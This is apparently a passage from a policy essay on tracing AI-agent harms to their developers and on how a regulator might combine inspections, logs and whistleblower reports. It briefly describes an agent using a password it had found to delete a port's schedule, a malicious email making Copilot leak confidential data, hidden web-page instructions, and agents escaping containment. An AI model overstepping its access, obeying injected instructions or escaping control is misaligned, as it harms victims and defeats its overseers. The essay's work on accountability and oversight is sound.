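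When an agent has no identifier, the cloud provider's customer records become more important. Banks have to check who their customers are, and cloud providers could do the same before renting out a server. Chan and colleagues point out that some online services know their users only by a pseudonym. Here, the forecasting firm paid with a company card, so the provider can identify the firm. The port needs to supply the exact time as well as the network address, because addresses can change and several customers can share one.

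A criminal could pay with a stolen card or launch the agent from a hacked server, and the records would then lead to another victim. Even accurate records only identify who rented the machine, and that often isn't the model's developer. Records would have helped more in the case of the German programming website, where the developer itself had apparently rented the machine.

The main objection to both proposals is the loss of privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowing. An engineer who used an agent to send a regulator a tip might be easier to find if the intermediary leaked its records, so the law would need to tightly restrict access to those records.

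### Thirty days to find the right company

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed using activity logs to connect an agent's behaviour with its user's choices after an incident. Developers already keep such logs, but often not for long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers "zero data retention", under which they normally store nothing.

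Keeping logs for thirty days may not be long enough for the port. If the cloud provider takes two weeks to name the forecasting firm, and the firm takes another two weeks to name the developer, the investigator reaches the developer on 3 April, but the developer deleted the logs on 31 March. If a victim took 54 days to notice a break-in, as OpenAI may have done in the Medicare case, the logs would be gone before the investigation began.

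On 6 March, the investigator could instead ask every developer that could plausibly be involved to preserve its logs from the day of the attack. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that developers extend when an incident needs further investigation. They also suggest longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents with access to bank accounts.

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act probably wouldn't help here. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), the Act requires logging throughout a system's lifetime and storage for at least six months. But these rules are among the Act's postponed requirements for high-risk systems, and an agent that collects shipping schedules may never count as high-risk. The Act also doesn't specify whether the logs must include an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory or tasks it passes to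 other agents. A log could therefore be lawful and still omit the command that deleted the schedule.

Developers say little in public about helping others trace their models. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 companies and found that only Microsoft and NVIDIA mentioned attribution of what happens downstream. The companies may do more in private. NVIDIA says it embeds watermarks, hidden patterns that identify text or images as the output of its models. Watermarks can help trace a fake photograph, but an attack may leave only a few short commands, which have little room for a pattern.

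Keeping everything for years would cost money and attract thieves, since people type medical details and business secrets into AI systems. Removing names only partly solves this, because Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from anonymised data. A developer could compromise by deleting conversations early and keeping a short record of which account ran which model, when, and which outside addresses its agents contacted. It could then tell the investigator whether one of its agents had reached the port, but it would no longer have the evidence of why.

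### When the developer has no logs

If the forecasting firm had downloaded an open-weight model, the developer might have no logs of its use. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, explain that usage data may still exist if a cloud company hosts the model. When people run the model on their own hardware, no cloud company has that data. Recognising the model would then identify its developer but not the operator, who may have removed its safeguards.

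The brand on an invoice may also be misleading. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identified models from many one-token answers (a token is a word or part of a word). Among 165 models, one that a company sold as its own flagship was statistically indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. When the method is set so that its two error rates are equal, it rejects 7.3% of true matches and accepts 7.3% of false ones. An investigator who had found the firm's supplier could use the method to check which model the supplier was selling, then demand records to settle the matter.

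### What the power to compel records adds

Transport accident boards can compel evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can subpoena documents and witnesses. It looks for the probable cause of a crash rather than someone to punish, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Stein and colleagues credit accident monitoring and investigation by transport boards with sharply reducing deaths, though only in high-income countries.

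A similar board for AI could order the cloud provider, the forecasting firm and the developer to preserve their records on the same day, instead of waiting for each to identify the next. It could compare their accounts and look for the causes of the agent's last mistake. Ezell and colleagues take their approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a pilot's error back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. At the port, the board might ask why the agent used a password it had found, why the firm let it act without approval, and whether the developer had trained it to put finishing tasks above almost everything else.

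Public information is rarely enough to trace a harm to a developer. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues note that the public notices described what happened but left out the details needed to explain why Copilot obeyed the email. An investigator would need Copilot's logs, its reasoning and documentation of its defences, and might have to rerun the incident on the same version of the model.

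The forecasting firm's instructions are another record that outsiders can't easily replace. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) identified a model's family and size from conversations 98% of the time, but its classifier was only about 63% accurate at identifying which of several sets of standing instructions an agent was following.

Investigators can't use a subpoena to recover deleted logs, so the law would need to require AI developers to keep records before anything goes wrong, as it requires aircraft to carry flight recorders. Even good records may leave the cause uncertain. After ChatGPT became excessively agreeable in 2025, OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" together. Logs of a model's written reasoning may not show the cause either, because that reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached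 its decision.

Keeping a board's reports out of court encourages people to speak openly, but it means a regulator or victim has to prove their case without them. Legislators would have to decide whether the regulator could use the underlying logs. If it couldn't, a developer might welcome the board's inquiry as a way to keep the logs from the regulator.

### From causing the harm to being at fault

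Suppose that every record survives and proves that the developer's model deleted the schedule. The developer may still have done nothing wrong. The same deletion could have any of these histories:

- The firm told the agent to get the schedules by any means and switched off the step that asks a person for approval.
- An attacker hid instructions on a web page that the agent read, using a trick that nobody had seen before.
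- The developer ran every test it had promised, and the model never used a password that it hadn't been given.
- The developer's own tests showed the model using stray passwords, and managers released it anyway to meet a deadline.

The attack logs might look almost the same in the last two cases. Only the test results and the record of who approved the release can tell the two cases apart, and those are the documents the developer has most reason to keep private.

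Even in the last history, the developer may not have breached a safety duty. Under California's SB 53, whether it did would depend largely on its own framework, which has to cover only catastrophic risks. In an ordinary negligence claim, the port would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the loss. Under strict liability, the port wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but it would still have to prove that the model caused the damage.

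An investigation can also find a fault that didn't cause the harm, such as a failure to test whether the model would help with biological weapons. A regulator could fine the developer for skipping the test, but the port couldn't use that failure to recover the cost of its lost schedule.

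## How should inspections and reports be combined?

The documents that show whether a developer is careful usually stay inside the company until someone demands them. A regulator can learn from a report which documents to demand, and inspectors can obtain them. Mookherjee and Png recommended leaving small offences to inspectors and adding investigations for large ones, but inspections also affect how well reports work, and vice versa.

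### Reports that tell inspectors where to look

The EU's AI Act has a formal procedure by which an outside warning can lead to a closer look at a model. Under Article 90, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the criteria for the stricter duties on models with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons, but the office doesn't have to act on it.

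A panel like this can filter out weak reports. In the earlier invented example, a rival's accusation was true only 14% of the time. If experts passed on 80% of the true accusations and 10% of the false ones, 57% of the accusations that reached the regulator would be true, though a fifth of the true accusations would never reach it. However, Article 90 concerns the risk a model poses rather than the developer's conduct, so an alert is unlikely to reveal that a developer skipped a test on a model that seems harmless.

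Even without tips, a regulator can choose inspections better by using data that companies report. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a programme in which OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, allocated some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have worked nearly as well.

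An AI regulator can't copy the method, because it has a handful of developers and few recorded harms to learn from. But the study suggests that a regulator can do fairly well by inspecting where it expects the most harm, even if it can't predict how much an inspection will help. Random inspections can also help a regulator learn whether its inspections work. Johnson and colleagues could estimate the benefit of an inspection because chance decided who was inspected. A regulator that only followed up reports would find this much harder.

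### Inspecting past offenders more often

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why firms mostly obeyed environmental rules even though agencies rarely inspected or fined them. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) describes Harrington's model, in which the regulator sorts firms into an ordinary group and a target group that it inspects more often and fines more heavily. A firm enters the target group when an inspector catches it breaking the rules and can leave after an inspector finds it complying.

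Suppose the regulator inspects 5% of the ordinary group each year and only warns violators there. In the target group it inspects 50% and fines violators $1 million. A violator in the target group therefore expects to pay $500,000 a year. If it complies, it avoids that fine and also has a 50% chance of returning to the ordinary group. It will comply if

c < p × F + δ × p × D, where D = p × F / (1 − δ × (1 − q))

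Here c is the yearly cost of compliance, p and q are the chances of inspection in the target and ordinary groups, F is the fine, and δ is how much the firm values a dollar next year relative to a dollar today. D is what a persistent violator would gain by being in the ordinary group rather than the target group. With δ = 0.9, D is about $3.4 million, so the firm will spend up to $2.05 million a year on compliance, four times the expected fine.

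But the firm will break the rules while it is in the ordinary group. It spends an average of 20 years there, followed by two in the target group, so it complies in one year out of 11. The regulator inspects it once every 11 years on average. If the regulator spread those inspections evenly and always imposed the $1 million fine, it would deter any firm that could comply for less than about $91,000 a year. Harrington's scheme is therefore better for expensive precautions, where the alternative is no compliance, and much worse for cheap ones.

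Friesen shows that targeting has no advantage if the regulator wants every firm to comply all the time. A firm that never breaks the rules has no reason to fear the target group, so the penalties in the ordinary group must be enough to deter violations. She also finds that a regulator could use fewer inspections by moving firms into the target group at random, but not when compliance is very expensive or the regulator wants a high level of compliance.

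The evidence for the model is mixed. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) found that people in a laboratory experiment changed their behaviour less sharply than the model predicts. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation for Harrington's puzzle, which is that an agency tolerates some violations to get better compliance elsewhere. An AI regulator might overlook a late document if the developer quickly repaired a gap in containment.

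With so few developers, the regulator could apply Harrington's idea to parts of a company's work. If inspectors found that a developer had misdescribed one safety test, they could check the test records for its next several releases and leave its other inspections unchanged.

### Random inspections that protect informants

An inspection that follows a tip may reveal that somebody talked. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, a wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate against an informant if the regulator intervenes. If the regulator intervenes only after a report, the wrongdoer knows when to punish the informant, who therefore keeps quiet. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the regulator must sometimes ignore a report, so that its actions reveal less about what it has heard.

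Suppose a developer has skipped a test and one engineer knows. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that she will report it. The regulator inspects after 30% of reports, and 10% of the time when it has received none. If inspectors arrive, the chance that she reported the developer is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.14 = 43%

The inspection has roughly doubled the developer's suspicion, but would have raised it to 100% if the regulator inspected only after reports. The developer's threat also becomes less effective. If it threatens to dismiss the employee after any inspection, she faces a 10% risk even if she doesn't report, and reporting raises that risk by 20 percentage points instead of 100.

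The drawback is slower action on true reports, since seven in ten don't lead to an inspection straight away. If the regulator gave each remaining report a new 30% chance of an inspection every month, 34% would still be waiting after three months.

A regulator that can't accept the delay could inspect after every report and also inspect more often without a report. To keep the developer's suspicion at 43%, it would have to inspect 33% of the time when it had no report. The overall chance of an inspection would rise from 14% to 47%, so the regulator would need more than three times as many inspectors. The engineer would also face that suspicion more often, because an inspection would always follow her report.

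Some evidence suggests that random inspections encourage reporting. Brazil's federal government chose municipalities for corruption audits by lottery. Muço (2019), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, found that after the government announced an audit, the likelihood of a complaint from that municipality rose to three or four times its earlier average. The increase was more than twice as large in the most corrupt third of municipalities as in the least corrupt. People may have felt safer complaining because the audit was coming anyway, or they may have thought that someone would finally listen. Muço's results don't separate these explanations, but either effect would be useful to a regulator.

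Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested deniability more directly in an experiment at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh, described in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*. They surveyed workers by phone and, for some of them, automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so that a worker whose answer appeared as a complaint could say the system had put it there. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290% from a rate of 1.5%, and those of sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%. The experiment did not involve inspections, but an AI regulator could run similar surveys too.

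For example, it could ask 100 employees of a developer whether they knew of a skipped test, and randomly record about a fifth of the answers as "yes" whatever people said. If 28 answers came back as "yes", the best estimate would be that 10% of the employees knew of one. If nobody knew of one, 28 or more "yes" answers would occur only about 3% of the time. The method would probably miss a violation that only two or three people knew about.

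Chassang and Padró i Miquel also warn that the number of reports depends on how the regulator responds to them. If reports fall after a regulator starts acting on every tip, developers may be behaving better, or employees may be more afraid to report. A regulator therefore can't judge its policy by the number of reports alone.

### How each route can weaken the other

Reports can take up all the time a regulator has for inspections. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates an authority that receives an average of 42 reports a month and can handle about half of the work. Users send 25 of these, organised groups of testers send 12 and experts send five. The simulation compares four policies: handling reports in order of arrival, at random, by priority, or by priority with an adjustment to cover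 different kinds of risk.

When the authority took reports in order of arrival, the backlog grew steadily. When it took the highest priorities first, the average potential damage in the reports it handled was about three times as high (559 versus 181, on an arbitrary scale). But in a version where people report less if the authority neglects their reports, users gradually reported less while experts reported more. The problems noticed mainly by users then returned.

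Much of this follows from the assumptions. Cebrian and colleagues assumed that experts report more damaging risks, so a policy of handling the most damaging risks first was bound to favour experts. They also assumed that neglect discourages people. They then applied the priority rule to about 152,000 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic language, but nobody had sent these to an authority as complaints, so they can't show whether neglected informants give up.

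The priority formula is also poorly suited to catastrophes. Each report scores log(1 + a × d), where a is how easily people could encounter or exploit the risk and d is the potential damage. The authority picks the set of reports with the highest total score that it has time to handle. A report with a × d = 10,000 scores 9.2, while one with a × d = 900 scores 6.8. If the first takes as long to handle as two reports like the second, the authority will choose the two smaller risks because they score 13.6 together, even though the larger risk is more than five times as serious as both combined.

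Simulations can show what a set of assumptions implies and which ones a regulator should check. For instance, an authority could measure whether people who never got a reply report again. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe their simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* as a way to generate hypotheses. In it, keeping the details of AI benchmarks secret brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few. The simulation doesn't cover inspections, but this result is a reason to test whether surprise questions work before relying on them.

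A regulator that follows reports can also neglect violations that nobody outside the company can see. Suppose most tips concern skipped tests, and inspectors therefore find eight skipped tests and two false safety statements in a year. If the regulator divides its time in the same proportion the next year, it will find even fewer false statements, and they will look rare in its records. It can avoid this by reserving some inspections that depend on neither reports nor past findings. These take time from following up reports, and extra random inspections achieved little in Gujarat, but the regulator there could see smoke, whereas these violations have no sign visible from outside.

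Inspections can discourage reports too, especially from developers. In the Harrington example, a developer that could comply for $1 million a year would lose about $1.7 million by moving to the target group. If reporting its own violation put it there, it might stay silent and risk California's fine for not reporting, which is at most $1 million. To avoid this, a regulator could move developers to the target group only for violations they failed to report. After a self-report, it would inspect just enough to check that the developer had fixed the problem.

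Developers may also keep fewer records if records lead to inspections. Heyes points out that an inspector can fail to notice a violation, or notice it but lack the evidence to support a penalty. Missing records make both more likely, so a regulator should treat unexplained gaps in a developer's records as a reason to inspect more.

### How a small regulator might divide its time

Suppose a regulator has 100 inspection days a year to look for the four example violations. The numbers in the table are invented. Half of the reports about skipped tests are true and each takes five days to check, so the regulator finds an average of one skipped test for every ten days it spends checking them. If finding one prevents $10 million of harm, each day of checking prevents an average of $1 million of harm.

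| Violation | Reports a year | Days to check each | Share that are true | Harm prevented by finding one | Value of a day checking reports | Value of a day inspecting without a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped test | 4 | 5 | 50% | $10 million | $1 million | $400,000 |
| False safety statement | 2 | 10 | 50% | $10 million | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Unreported incident | 12 | 5 | 25% | $5 million | $250,000 | $50,000 |
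| Uncontained agents | 1 | 10 | 50% | $20 million | $1 million | $500,000 |

The last column assumes that inspectors without a report need 25 days to find a skipped test, 50 to find a false statement, 100 to find an unreported incident and 40 to find uncontained agents. The column's values apply to the first 30 days spent on each violation. The value of another day halves after every 30 days, because inspectors have already checked the most likely places.

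The regulator prevents the most harm by starting with the most valuable uses of its 100 days. It spends 50 days checking all reports except those about unreported incidents, 30 looking for uncontained agents and 20 looking for skipped tests, which prevents $63 million of harm. Spending all 100 days checking reports would prevent about $53 million, and ignoring reports would prevent about $37 million.

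The regulator that only checks reports would find more violations, six a year instead of five, because many would be unreported incidents that do less harm. Under the better plan, the regulator could ask developers about those incidents in writing, as OSHA did with less serious complaints, and send inspectors if several reports suggested a pattern.

This plan could expose informants. The regulator would check safety statements only after a report, so the developer would know from any such check that somebody had talked. Moving ten inspection days from skipped tests to unprompted checks of safety statements would prevent $2 million less harm, not counting the effect of any extra reports. But one in three checks of safety statements would then be unrelated to any report, which would give informants some cover. If that produced one more true report every few years, the change would probably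 be worth the cost.

One set of release records can reveal several violations, so real inspections also overlap more than those in the table. The table therefore underestimates the value of unprompted inspections.

### When the harm would be irreversible

Bommasani and colleagues warn that powerful AI could cause "potentially irreversible harms", though they say experts disagree about how likely these are. If uncontained agents could do such harm, finding them in time matters much more, because neither compensation nor repair would undo it. Suppose the regulator therefore values each discovery of uncontained agents at $100 million instead of $20 million. The best use of its 100 days changes as follows.

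| Use of inspection days | Harm can be repaired | Agents could do irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Checking reports of skipped tests | 20 | 20 |
| Checking reports of false statements | 20 | 0 |
| Checking reports of unreported incidents | 0 | 0 |
| Checking reports of uncontained agents | 10 | 10 |
| Looking for skipped tests without a report | 20 | 0 |
| Looking for uncontained agents without a report | 30 | 70 |

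The share of time that doesn't depend on reports rises from 50% to 70%. The regulator finds about 3.7 violations a year instead of five, but it prevents $189 million of harm, compared with $163 million if it had kept to the original plan.

The result is sensitive to the value the regulator places on each discovery, which nobody can measure. If that value were $200 million, the regulator would spend all 100 days on uncontained agents, and developers would soon learn that it was checking nothing else. It should therefore reserve a minimum number of days for each type of violation. It should also treat a report of a false statement about containment as a report of uncontained agents, rather than leave it unread.

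An engineer who reports that AI agents can reach the internet may give the regulator time to act, while a victim usually reports only after the agents have escaped. Protecting whistleblowers therefore does more to prevent irreversible harm than giving victims a complaint form.

Harrington's scheme is unsuitable here because it lets firms with clean records break the rules for years before anyone checks. The regulator should inspect containment as often at developers with no past violations as at others. It also can't leave 70% of warnings about uncontained agents waiting to protect the people who sent them, but under the second plan it may not need to. If every inspection for uncontained agents takes ten days, seven out of eight happen without a report. Even if the regulator acts on every warning at once, the developer can then infer only a one-in-eight chance that an employee prompted the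 visit.
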